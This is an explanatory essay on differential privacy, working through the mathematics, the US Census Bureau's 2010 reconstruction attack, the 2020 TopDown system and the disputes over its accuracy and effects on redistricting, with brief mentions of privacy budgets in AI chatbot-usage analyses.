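# Differential privacy and public trust: what the US Census dispute suggests for publishing statistics about AI training data and evaluations

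## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on methods of publishing statistics. A method meets the condition if any given output is almost equally likely whether or not any one record, usually one person's, is in the data. Publishers generally meet it by adding random noise to their figures. Computer scientists defined it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 Census. Many people who rely on census figures came to distrust both the figures and the Bureau. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from its products.

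Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) hold records that raise a similar problem, such as users' conversations, training documents and results on secret tests. They could also publish noisy statistics about those records. Whether readers should trust these statistics depends partly on what the mathematics guarantees. The guarantee is precise but narrow, and it leaves out much of what readers want to know about the statistics.

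### How exact totals expose a person

Suppose a firm reports each month how many of its current employees made a claim for depression treatment on the company health plan last year. The total is 40 in January and 39 in February. Between the two reports, only Ana left the firm and nobody joined. A colleague who knows this can compare the totals and learn that Ana was treated for depression.

Neither total names anyone, and each would look harmless alone. The leak comes from combining exact figures with something the colleague already knew. A publisher cannot reliably prevent this by vetting tables one at a time, because it does not know what its readers know or what other tables they will see. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical records that had no names, by matching gender, postcode and birth date against the voter register.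 Totals carry a related risk. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker with enough accurate statistics can rebuild almost the whole database behind them.

### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed to limit how far the probabilities of a method's outputs can shift when one row of the database changes. They called the condition "ε-indistinguishability", and the present name came soon afterwards. In the same year Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a small allowance, δ, for unlikely events. With both parts, a randomised publishing method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

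Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The firm's list of claimants with Ana on it and the same list without her are adjacent datasets. For any event, such as the published total being above 42, the probability with Ana on the list can be at most e^ε times the probability without her, plus δ. Either list can be D, so the limit applies in both directions. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so Ana's presence can change the probability of any event only slightly. At ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

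The probabilities in the definition come only from the method's own random draws. The definition assumes nothing about what an observer knows, so the guarantee holds even against a colleague who could name every other claimant. It also rules out any method that uses no randomness, unless the method's output doesn't depend on the data. For example, rounding to the nearest ten always turns a count of 45 claimants into 50 and a count of 44 into 40, so an observer who knows about 44 claimants can tell whether there is one more. Adding that claimant raises the probability of publishing 50 from zero to one, which no finite ε allows.

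Even a small allowance δ can permit a serious privacy failure. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a method that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This method satisfies the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. Publishers therefore set δ far below 1/n to make such a total failure very unlikely. When δ = 0, the condition is called pure differential privacy, which is the version used in the example of the firm's total.

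Adjacent datasets differ by one *unit of privacy*, which the publisher chooses. The firm might count claims instead of claimants. If Ana filed ten claims, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 for each claim gives her only ε = 5, because the effects of the ten records multiply. The usual fix is to cap the number of claims each person can contribute and increase the noise in proportion, so a cap of ten requires ten times as much noise. Near and Darais consider the unit in many ways more important to real privacy than ε. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 coffees that a stand sells in a month. Protecting each purchase would not stop an observer from working out that this customer buys a lot of coffee.

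The choice of protected unit also matters for AI companies. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system for summarising what people use chatbots for, which treats each conversation as a separate protected record. A person who has hundreds of conversations therefore gets much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests, unless the operator also limits how many of them enter the data. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) warns that a narrow unit lets an organisation report an attractively small ε while creating "a false sense of privacy".

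Two publishers can quote the same ε but offer different guarantees, because the meaning of "differ by one" varies. Some definitions count adding or removing a record, as above, while others count replacing one record with another. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so a method with ε = 0.5 under the add-or-remove definition may guarantee only ε = 1 under replacement.

### A count of 40

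The standard way to make a simple count differentially private is to add noise from the Laplace distribution. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and a scale parameter sets its width. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, and Dwork and colleagues proved that noise of scale 1/ε is then enough. If one person could change a statistic by up to k, the scale would have to be k/ε.

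In the January total, the true count is 40 and ε is 0.5, so the scale of the noise is 2. Suppose the noise is 3.2 and the firm publishes 43.2. Since there are 39 other claimants, the noise must have been 3.2 if Ana claimed and 4.2 if she did not. Under the Laplace distribution, noise of 3.2 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as noise of 4.2. The colleague can therefore multiply the odds that Ana claimed by 1.65 and no more, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 62%.

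The same ceiling applies to every other figure the firm might have published. A figure above 40 raises the colleague's belief that Ana is on the list to 62%, a figure below 39 lowers it to 38%, and a figure between 39 and 40 leaves it somewhere between the two. When Ana is on the list, the published figure is above 40 half the time. About 30% of the time it is below 39, and the colleague's belief moves the wrong way. The guarantee limits how far the published figure can move a belief, but not how sure the colleague can end up. A colleague who started out 90% sure could reach at most about 94%, and one who started at 10% could reach at most about 15%.

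Stronger protection, meaning a smaller ε, makes published figures less accurate. The chance that Laplace noise shifts a figure by more than t in either direction is e^(−εt), so 95% of draws fall within about 3/ε of zero, or about 6 at ε = 0.5 and about 30 at ε = 0.1.

| ε | Error in 95% of draws | Highest belief, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | within 30 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | within 6 | 62% |
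| 1 | within 3 | 73% |
| 7 | within 0.4 | 99.9% |

The size of the noise does not depend on the size of the count. An error of 6 is 15% of a count of 40 but 0.015% of a count of 40,000, so the noise barely affects large totals and mainly distorts figures for small places and small groups. No method can entirely remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016, a revision of the 2006 paper) explains that ε has to be at least about one divided by the number of records to produce any useful statistic. Designers of encryption aim for negligible leakage, but a publisher of statistics has to accept some, because a figure that did not depend on the individuals in the data could not describe the population.

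### Many releases from the same data

The February total also needs noise. If the firm draws new noise at ε = 0.5, the gap between the two published totals has a standard deviation of 4, which hides the one-person difference that gave Ana away. *Composition* is the rule that privacy budgets add up across releases, so two releases at ε = 0.5 together satisfy ε = 1. For the 39 people in both totals, this raises the ceiling from 62% to 73%. The total ε stays at 0.5 for Ana, who was only in the January data.

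Adding privacy budgets corresponds to multiplying an attacker's odds. Küchler and colleagues describe an attacker who reaches 75% confidence about a person from each of two independent releases. If the attacker knows that the person is either in both datasets or in neither, the attacker can combine the releases to reach 90% confidence, since 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and multiplying those odds together gives 9 to 1.

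Twelve monthly totals at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 6 for a person who is in all of them, which raises the ceiling to 99.8%. If the true count stays at 40 all year, averaging the twelve noisy totals cancels most of the noise and usually gives a figure within about one of the true count. The firm could instead split a budget of 0.5 across the whole year, but each monthly figure would then be off by up to about 72 in 95% of draws, which is useless for a count of 40. A publisher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which statistics to report accurately.

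The firm can publish some extra detail without weakening the privacy guarantee. If it splits its claimants by department, each person is counted in only one department, so every count can have noise at ε = 0.5 without raising the total ε above 0.5. But the count for a department with four claimants could then be off by up to 6.

Composition holds even when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, and even when the publishers do not coordinate. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish at ε, and a patient of both has a combined guarantee of 2ε. Both hospitals have kept their own guarantees, but the patient's exposure is larger than either hospital's published number, so the ε for a single release is only part of the information a person would need.

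Publishers with many tables often use variants of the definition that bound the total privacy loss more tightly than plain addition does. Analysts convert these variants back to ε and δ to compare guarantees, but the same guarantee can be described by more than one pair of values, and publishers can choose which to report. Near and Darais give an example in which ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰ describe the same guarantee equally well. Readers can learn little from an ε reported without its δ and its unit of privacy.

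*Post-processing*, meaning any change to noisy figures after the publisher has added the noise, uses up no budget. The firm can round 43.2 to 43, replace a negative count with zero or adjust a table so that its columns add up, and the guarantee still holds. This is because the guarantee covers "every set S of possible outputs". Suppose a computation takes the published figure and returns "yes" or "no". The figures that produce "yes" form one such set, so the inequality already applies to them. No computation can reveal more about Ana than the published figure already does, as long as it does not go back to the confidential list.

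Liu and colleagues rely on both rules in URANIA. Its total ε is the sum of the budgets for grouping conversations into clusters, estimating each cluster's size and counting keywords. A language model then summarizes each cluster from the noisy keywords alone, so this step uses no further budget.

Post-processing can still harm accuracy, even though it doesn't affect privacy. If a department has no claimants and the firm replaces negative noisy counts with zero, the published count will average 1 instead of 0 at ε = 0.5, because this removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones. Adding up a thousand such empty cells would give a total about 1,000 people too high.

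### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy is defined by comparing what a method would do with two datasets. The definition doesn't cover whether a published figure is right, which is what readers usually want to know.

The firm can publish its whole method, including the formula, the computer code, ε and the shape of the noise. A reader who sees 43.2 then knows that the method gives a figure within 6 of the recorded count in 95% of draws, and can treat 37 to 49 as a reasonable range. But the reader cannot know that the noise added to this figure was 3.2. Anyone who knew that could subtract it and recover the count of 40, so the firm has to keep the noise value secret for as long as it wants to protect the count. Over a thousand such figures, about fifty will be wrong by more than 6, and no outsider can tell which fifty. A researcher studying averages can work with this, but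 knowing the error distribution is less helpful to someone responsible for one small town, whose figure may be among the fifty.

Publishing the details of a differentially private method does not weaken its privacy guarantee. Dwork and colleagues report a result by Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou that limits how well an observer who knows the method completely can test a claim about one person. The test's chance of accepting a true claim is at most e^ε times its chance of accepting a false one. At ε = 0.5, a test with a 5% chance of accepting a false claim has at most about an 8% chance of accepting a true one. Publishing the details of older kinds of noise would weaken the protection, so the Census Bureau had to withhold details of the several ways it altered records in earlier censuses. As a result, according to boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, people could not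 assess how that noise might have biased their calculations. With differential privacy they can, at least until post-processing complicates the assessment.

The noise is also only one source of error. If five employees paid for treatment themselves, the list has 40 people but 45 had treatment. The range of 37 to 49 accounts only for the noise added to the list's count, not for errors in the list itself. Those errors may be much larger than the noise, and they may consistently push the count up or down, whereas Laplace noise averages out to zero. A precise statement about the noise could therefore make readers more confident in the data than they should be.

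Differential privacy also leaves open whether the publisher did what it described. It is a property of the method that produced a number, so readers can't verify it from the number alone. A published 43.2 could have come from a method with ε = 0.5, from one with ε = 0.1, or from someone making it up. The 2006 paper assumed a trusted server. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that the work began with a "trusted and trustworthy curator" in mind, specifically the Census Bureau. *Our Data, Ourselves* was an attempt to do without such a curator by having the participants generate the noise together, which works if fewer than a third of them misbehave. Researchers have since designed ways for a publisher to prove that it drew its noise honestly, but without safeguards like these, readers have to take the publisher's word.

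Honest publishers can also make mistakes when programming differential privacy. Near and Darais compare the task to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend well-tested software libraries. They add that the guarantee covers only what the publisher deliberately releases through the method. It does not cover theft of the original list, or exact figures that the publisher releases from the same data alongside the noisy ones.

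Differential privacy deliberately does not protect facts about whole groups. In an example from the revised 2006 paper, a study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and an observer who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. Alice may well mind, but the observer would have drawn the same conclusion from the study without her data, so Dwork and colleagues do not count it as a loss of privacy caused by taking part. A method that blocked such conclusions would also block scientific findings. Differential privacy therefore offers no remedy to a community that objects to what a statistic reveals about it as a whole. For a small group such as a household, the protection weakens gradually as the group grows. If each person has a guarantee of ε, a family of five on the same list has a joint guarantee of 5ε.

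The mathematics does not determine which ε is acceptable. In the 2006 paper, ε is "a parameter chosen by policy". Near and Darais report a rough consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, yet many organisations have used values between 1 and 20. Küchler and colleagues consider the worst-case guarantee practically meaningless from about 7 upwards. This is easy to confirm for a single count, since at ε = 7 rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number gives the true count 97% of the time. In more complicated settings, the best known attacks are often much less successful than the theory allows, and some publishers defend large values on that basis. Their defence may be reasonable, but it relies on what attackers have managed so far, and differential privacy was appealing because it did not depend on guesses about attackers.

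When NIST issued its final guidelines in March 2025, Gary Howarth, who worked on them, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Somebody has to weigh the benefit of a more accurate figure to the people who use it against the larger risk to the people whose data it includes. These are often different people, and they may still disagree about how much accuracy to give up, even when a formula shows exactly how much each step of protection reduces it.

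## Why did the Census Bureau adopt it, and how did the 2020 system work?

Title 13 of the US Code, enacted in 1954, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. Because the law states this as a flat prohibition, the Bureau could not start by weighing accuracy against risk. The rule goes back to a 1929 act, and every employee swears a lifelong oath to uphold it. Title 13 does not define how sure a reader must be before a person counts as identified, so the Bureau has had to judge which methods protect confidentiality well enough.

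Census confidentiality is meant partly to encourage people to answer. Until 1840, as boyd and Sarathy recount, marshals posted census returns in the town square so that neighbours could correct them. The government stopped when it saw that the practice made people wary of answering. During the Second World War, a special law overrode the confidentiality protection, and officials used census data in the internment of Japanese Americans.

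### Suppression, then swapping

For the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau withheld certain tables for areas with few people or households. This suppression became hard to sustain once users wanted figures for every census block, the smallest unit on the Bureau's maps. States build voting districts out of blocks, which they cannot do if many blocks have no data.

From 1990 the Bureau therefore relied mainly on swapping. It picked households that stood out from their neighbours, exchanged their records with those of similar households elsewhere, and produced its tables from the altered file. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* gives an example from Liberty Island in New York, where the Bureau swapped the records of a white married couple with those of an Asian household in 2010. The Bureau kept the swapping rate and the selection rules secret.

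*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, argues that these methods worked extremely well. It finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

### From a theorem to an experiment

The case against the old methods began with a theorem that Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003. Suppose a database records a secret "yes" or "no" for each of n people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". Each answer lets the attacker rule out every version of the database that would have given a clearly different count. A version that is wrong about many people will give a badly wrong count for some group, so enough questions will eliminate it even if the answers contain small errors. Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker can recover almost all the secrets with a manageable number of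 questions unless the errors are at least on the order of √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of two or three in each answer give almost no protection.

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census about 309 million people, or nearly 500 for each person. The theorem concerns groups that the attacker chooses freely, so it did not prove that these tables were unsafe. But executives told boyd and Sarathy that the Bureau's leaders were worried in 2010 and kept using swapping because it was too late to build anything else. After that census, they recruited John Abowd, an economist at Cornell University, as chief scientist, and he led a team that attacked the Bureau's own tables.

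*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack in full. The team tried to rebuild every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. In a tiny block, anyone can do this by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his record, which no single table contained in full.

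For larger blocks, the team used software that treats each published count as an equation, with the numbers of residents of each type as the unknowns, and searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations at once. *Equitable differential privacy* reports early results in which 46.48% of the rebuilt records agreed with a confidential record on all five facts, and 70.98% did if age could be off by a year. The 2023 paper puts exact agreement at 46.6%, and agreement at 91.9% when ages are grouped into the 38 bands that the block tables support. A match means only that the Bureau's file contains a record that agrees with the rebuilt one. It does not supply a name, although *Equitable differential privacy* calls these matches re-identifications.

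To attach names, the team linked the rebuilt records to a second file that listed people's names, addresses, sexes and ages. Where a person in that file matched a rebuilt record, the team copied over the race and ethnicity from the record, then checked them against the person's real census answers. One version of the second file came from commercial data sold around 2010. The other came from the census itself, with race and ethnicity removed, to simulate an attacker with excellent information.

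In the Bureau's first results, the attack using commercial data made 52 million correct inferences. The better-informed attack was correct for about 180 million people, or 58% of the population, according to the computer scientist Jessica Hullman's blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). After refinements, Abowd and colleagues reported 68 million correct inferences out of 166 million attempts with the commercial data, and 209 million out of 268 million with the census-quality data.

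### How much of this was chance?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that nobody had asked how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated random records from national statistics and concluded that chance would account for most of the matches in the Bureau's experiment. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 160 combinations of sex and age, so an invented person has about a 47% chance of sharing both with somebody in a block of 100 people. Race is often easy to guess too, because neighbours tend to be the same race.

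In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) predicted that everyone in a block belonged to its majority race and ethnicity, and argued that such predictions are ordinary statistical inference, which the Bureau intends its tables to support.

Abowd and colleagues disputed the simulation's method because it let one common type of record match many invented ones, whereas they used each record only once. They accepted that, with the commercial data, guessing the majority was right more often on average than the reconstruction, but argued that averages are the wrong way to judge whether confidentiality was breached.

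Differential privacy compares what an attacker can infer about a person from the published tables with what the attacker could infer if that person had not answered the census, and the reply uses the same comparison. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white only, so an attacker can guess that any given resident is white, whether or not that resident answered. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, the same guess is wrong for the Asian resident. If the tables let an attacker infer that person's race correctly, it is only because that person's own answer is in them.

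The team therefore looked at blocks with only one possible reconstruction, and within them at people who were the only resident of their sex and age band and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. The table compares how often each method's inferences were correct.

| People and attacker's data | Reconstruction | Guessing the majority | Guessing in proportion to the block's mix |
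|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unique and unlike their neighbours, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unique and unlike their neighbours, census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The first two rows support Ruggles and Van Riper's argument that the national totals are not evidence of a breach. The last two rows show that there was a breach, and that it affected the people swapping was supposed to protect. Hullman had noticed part of this pattern in 2021. Her main objection, as Ruggles summarizes it in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, was that reconstruction does beat chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

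The exposed group numbers 3.4 million people. With the census-quality data, the attack made an inference about 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. The old method, swapping, probably protected most of the others by moving their records. A wider, less exposed group consists of 23.8 million people who differed from their neighbours in blocks of fewer than 100 residents. For them, the attack was right more than half the time, at least 32.6 percentage points better than proportional guessing.

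Muralidhar (2022) also objected, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that many sets of records can produce the same tables, so an attacker who finds one set cannot know that it is the real one. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two such sets could differ. With ages grouped into bands, only one set of records fits the tables for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ between sets. Muralidhar's objection therefore holds for many blocks but not most, and an attacker can work out which ones from public data alone. Even for blocks with only one possible set, the attacker can be certain only of the records after swapping, which may differ from people's actual answers.

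The experiment also demonstrated a fairly modest harm. An attacker who already has someone's name, address, sex and age learns that person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues warn that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows, but they did not test this. Whether the results justified a new system depends on how one reads Title 13. If the law forbids any disclosure that the tables make possible, the old system had failed. If it requires protection only against harms that are likely to occur, the lack of any known case is considerable evidence that the old system was adequate.

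The Bureau interpreted its duty of confidentiality strictly, and in 2018 it announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 Census. Abowd and colleagues later tested the alternatives on 2010 data. The 1980 suppression rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. Randomly swapping 5% of homes left the attack about 98% accurate for the most exposed group. Swapping half still left it about 75% accurate, and made most statistics far less accurate than the new system did.

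### How TopDown turns answers into published tables

The new system's main component is the TopDown Algorithm. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. These data cover each person's block, race, ethnicity, whether they are 18 or over, and whether they live in a household or in one of seven kinds of group quarters, such as prisons and student housing. The answers allow 2,016 combinations in each of 5.9 million blocks, which makes nearly 12 billion counts. The country has only about 330 million people, so at least 97% of these counts must be zero.

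The system takes noisy measurements at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. At each level it counts people in several ways, from simple breakdowns by race or voting age to all 2,016 combinations, and it adds fresh noise to every count. The noise comes from the discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution restricted to whole numbers. If the Bureau had measured only the blocks and added them up, the errors would have accumulated, and the total for a county of 2,500 blocks would have had noise 50 times as large as the noise in one block.

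The noisy measurements are inconsistent with one another, and some are negative. Post-processing corrects this starting at the national level, which is why the algorithm is called TopDown. It finds the national table that best fits the national measurements without any negative counts, giving more weight to the more precise measurements, and rounds it to whole numbers. It then holds that table fixed while fitting the state tables, which have to add up to it, and repeats the process at each lower level, down to census blocks.

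Suppose the system has already fixed a county's population at 1,000, and the noisy measurements for its three tracts are 412, 305 and 290, which add up to 1,007. If all three are equally precise, the best fit subtracts 2⅓ from each, giving 409⅔, 302⅔ and 287⅔. Rounding has to preserve the total, so two tracts go up and one goes down, for instance to 410, 303 and 287. The real problem is harder because counts can't be negative, and this constraint introduces a bias in small places. To limit this bias, the system usually fits the total population first and then the detailed breakdown.

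*Writing individual records.* The final table gives a whole number of people for every combination of characteristics in every block. The system writes one record for each person, and the Bureau's ordinary software counts these records to produce the published tables. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the new method had to feed the existing tabulation system. That system needs individual records, so the counts could not be negative or fractional. Using one set of records also makes all the tables agree with each other, which users expect, although the records do not describe real people.

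Towns and tribal areas often cut across counties and tracts, so the system would have had to build their counts from many noisy parts. The Bureau therefore gave American Indian and Alaska Native areas their own branch of the hierarchy and regrouped blocks into custom block groups that follow local boundaries more closely. The published tables still use the official boundaries.

### What the system left exact

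Some figures bypass the noise altogether. The Bureau chose three kinds of invariant for the redistricting data:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block

The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and the Bureau considered exact state totals the most transparent way to meet that requirement. It kept the other two counts exact for a practical reason: it already shares the number of addresses of each type with local governments, which help keep its address list up to date. The data for a block with a prison will therefore show a prison with at least one person in it, but the number of people there is noisy, as is every other population count below the state level.

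An invariant, a figure published exactly, amounts to an infinite privacy-loss budget for that figure, and Abowd and colleagues leave invariants out of their accounting. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, argue that the privacy guarantee still applies, but only to comparisons between datasets that share the same exact totals. They note that, on a narrow reading of the definition, neither swapping nor TopDown is differentially private, since both leave some totals exact. They also describe swapping formally in the same terms, which makes the two methods easier to compare. But comparing budgets alone is not fair, because the two methods keep different figures exact.

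### The size of the budget and its division

TopDown measures privacy loss with a parameter called ρ (rho), which belongs to a variant of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Like ε, it adds up across measurements, and a larger value means weaker protection. The unit of privacy is one person's record, which a neighbouring dataset replaces with a different one. A given ρ corresponds to a whole curve of ε and δ values. A standard formula converts ρ into ε for any chosen δ:

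ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The final budget for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing units. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives an ε of about 18.2. The Bureau used a somewhat tighter conversion but announced a higher ε, 19.61, because it converted the two parts separately, to 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, and added the results.

The Bureau chose this number to meet demands for accuracy, without first fixing a maximum privacy loss. Its trial releases of 2019 and early 2020 used ε = 6, and those of late 2020 used ρ = 0.1885, or an ε of about 4.4. The Bureau then set an accuracy target for redistricting. In at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of the enumerated share. In months of experiments on 2010 data, the smallest budget that met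 this target was ρ = 1.095. Demographers and other users asked for more accuracy for their own purposes, and the final budget was more than double that figure.

| Level | Share of the budget for people | Share of the budget for housing |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| State | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| County | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Tract | 16.8% | 35.5% |
| Custom block group | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Block | 4.0% | 12.1% |

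In the April 2021 trial release, blocks received about half of the privacy budget for data about people, but the final settings moved most of that share to larger areas. A smaller share means more noise. The noise in a county's measured total population has a standard deviation of about 2.2 people, whatever the county's size. The noise in each of a block's 2,016 detailed counts has a standard deviation of about 3.2, although nearly all of the true counts are zero.

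### Was the guarantee worth anything at this size?

At ε = 18.2, the factor e^ε is about 80 million, which would allow the published data to turn a one-in-a-million suspicion about somebody into 99% confidence. This ε is also far above the value of about 7 at which Küchler and colleagues consider the worst-case guarantee practically meaningless. Critics concluded that the Bureau had damaged its data for an empty guarantee. Later releases from the same census used more of the privacy budget, so the total ε for one person is even higher.

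Abowd and colleagues reply that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. With this kind of noise, the privacy loss exceeds 18.2 at most about once in ten billion times, and it is typically far smaller. Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the country and has narrowed one person's record down to two possibilities, which differ in everything the system measures. The noisy measurements for people would typically shift the odds towards the truth by a factor of about 13 (e^2.56). The attacker's best guess would be right about 87% of the time, so the protection would be weak, but the attacker would still be far from certain.

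The defenders also argue that most of the budget has no bearing on any one fact about a person. For example, almost a third of the budget for people went to measuring how each state's population divides between tribal areas and the rest of the state, which doesn't help an attacker who already knows which of the two a person lives in. A person's exact block within a custom block group affects only the block-level measurements, and Abowd and colleagues say that moving budget away from blocks improved the protection of location. Readers can use the published budget shares to calculate the protection for each fact, again assuming an attacker who knows everything else and is choosing between two possibilities.

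| What the attacker doesn't know | ρ that applies | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 2.56 | 17.9 | 87% |
| Race | 1.01 | 10.7 | 76% |
| Block within a custom block group | 0.10 | 3.2 | 59% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so this attacker learns little about a person's exact block but considerably more about their race. The defenders are therefore right that the headline number exaggerates the danger, but how much it does so depends on which fact the attacker is guessing. The guarantee is not strong for race, which the Bureau studied in its own experiment.

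Real attackers know much less than this one, and a practical test was more reassuring. In the 2023 reconstruction paper, Abowd and colleagues ran the new system on the 2010 data, using the settings the Bureau had approved for its more detailed 2020 tables, and repeated their attack. For the most exposed group, the attack's accuracy fell from about 95% to 22%, roughly the same as proportional guessing. This is good evidence that the system defeats the attack that prompted it, though a better attack might still succeed. With a budget this large, the case for the system's safety depends on such tests as well as on the theorem.

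Neither the table nor the test shows what the exact figures add to an attacker's knowledge. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the algorithm's effects on redistricting, calls its overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". Bailie and colleagues add that the effects of the invariants and the budget on privacy are not directly comparable, so there is still no agreed way to combine them into one measure of how much the 2020 Census revealed.

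## How accurate were the published figures, and who could tell?

People who drew voting districts or planned schools wanted to know how much the new system would change their figures. They needed counts of the same places with and without the noise, but the law barred the Bureau from publishing the counts without noise, which were confidential. As a substitute, the Bureau published trial releases called *demonstration files* from 2019 to 2021. For each one, it ran the new system on its confidential records from the 2010 Census and published the result, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had.

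However, swapping had already altered those tables. Suppose a block had three Asian residents, swapping cut the published 2010 count to one, and the new system turned the three into four. A user comparing the two tables would see an error of three people, when the new system's real error was one. If both methods are typically off by 3 people, independently and without bias, their tables will typically differ by about 4.2 people (the square root of 9 + 9). On average, then, the comparison made the new system look less accurate than it was.

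This problem affected the race figures but not total population. The Bureau swapped households only with others that had the same number of people and the same number of adults, so swapping did not change any block's total or voting-age population. For those two figures, any difference between the tables was error introduced by the new system.

The settings also kept changing. In April 2021 the Bureau published files at ε = 12.2 and ε = 4.5 and gave the public a month to comment. It announced its final settings in June but didn't release a demonstration file that used them until August.

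### How post-processing moves people

Post-processing can favour some places over others, even though the noise does not. For example, a county of 10,000 people might have 100 blocks with 100 residents each and 1,000 empty blocks. The publisher adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to every block and sets negative counts to zero. As with the firm's empty departments, each empty block gains one person on average, so together they gain about 1,000. If the county's total has to stay at 10,000, the inhabited blocks must lose about 10 residents each.

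A best fit of the kind TopDown uses reduces the bias but still shifts population from fuller places to emptier ones. With these simple noisy counts, it subtracts the same amount from every block and sets any negative result to zero. In this county the amount is about 2.65, so each inhabited block loses 2.65 people on average and the empty blocks gain about 265 in total.

A larger privacy budget reduces the bias further because it reduces the noise. The exact housing counts also help, since a block with no housing and no group quarters has to stay empty. But the bias also affects counts of particular groups, and nearly all of those counts are zero at block level. The published count for a small minority can be too high in blocks where none of its members live and too low in blocks where some do.

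### Could states still draw equal districts?

US courts use the published census counts to judge whether voting districts have equal populations. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the counts contain errors but did not accept this as an excuse for unequal congressional districts. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues note in *Census TopDown* that more than half of the states keep their congressional districts within one person of each other, although no rule requires it.

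In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested what would happen if mapmakers kept treating the figures as exact. They used software to draw thousands of realistic district maps from the published 2010 tables and from each of the two April files, then measured every map again with the other datasets. On average, a precinct's population differed from the published 2010 count by 18 people (about 1%) at ε = 12.2 and by 33 people at ε = 4.5.

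For Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts, the software drew 10,000 maps from the ε = 12.2 file, keeping each district within 0.1% of the average, or about 700 people. When measured with the 2010 counts, 9,915 of the maps broke that limit. A map fails if even one district is outside the limit, so most districts in a failed map may still have been within it. Across 70 existing congressional districts in several states, the population changed by 308 people on average, or about 0.04%. In two districts in and around Philadelphia, the average change was 2,151 people. Smaller districts had larger percentage errors. In some of the tests on Louisiana's state senate, every map failed even with a limit of 1%.

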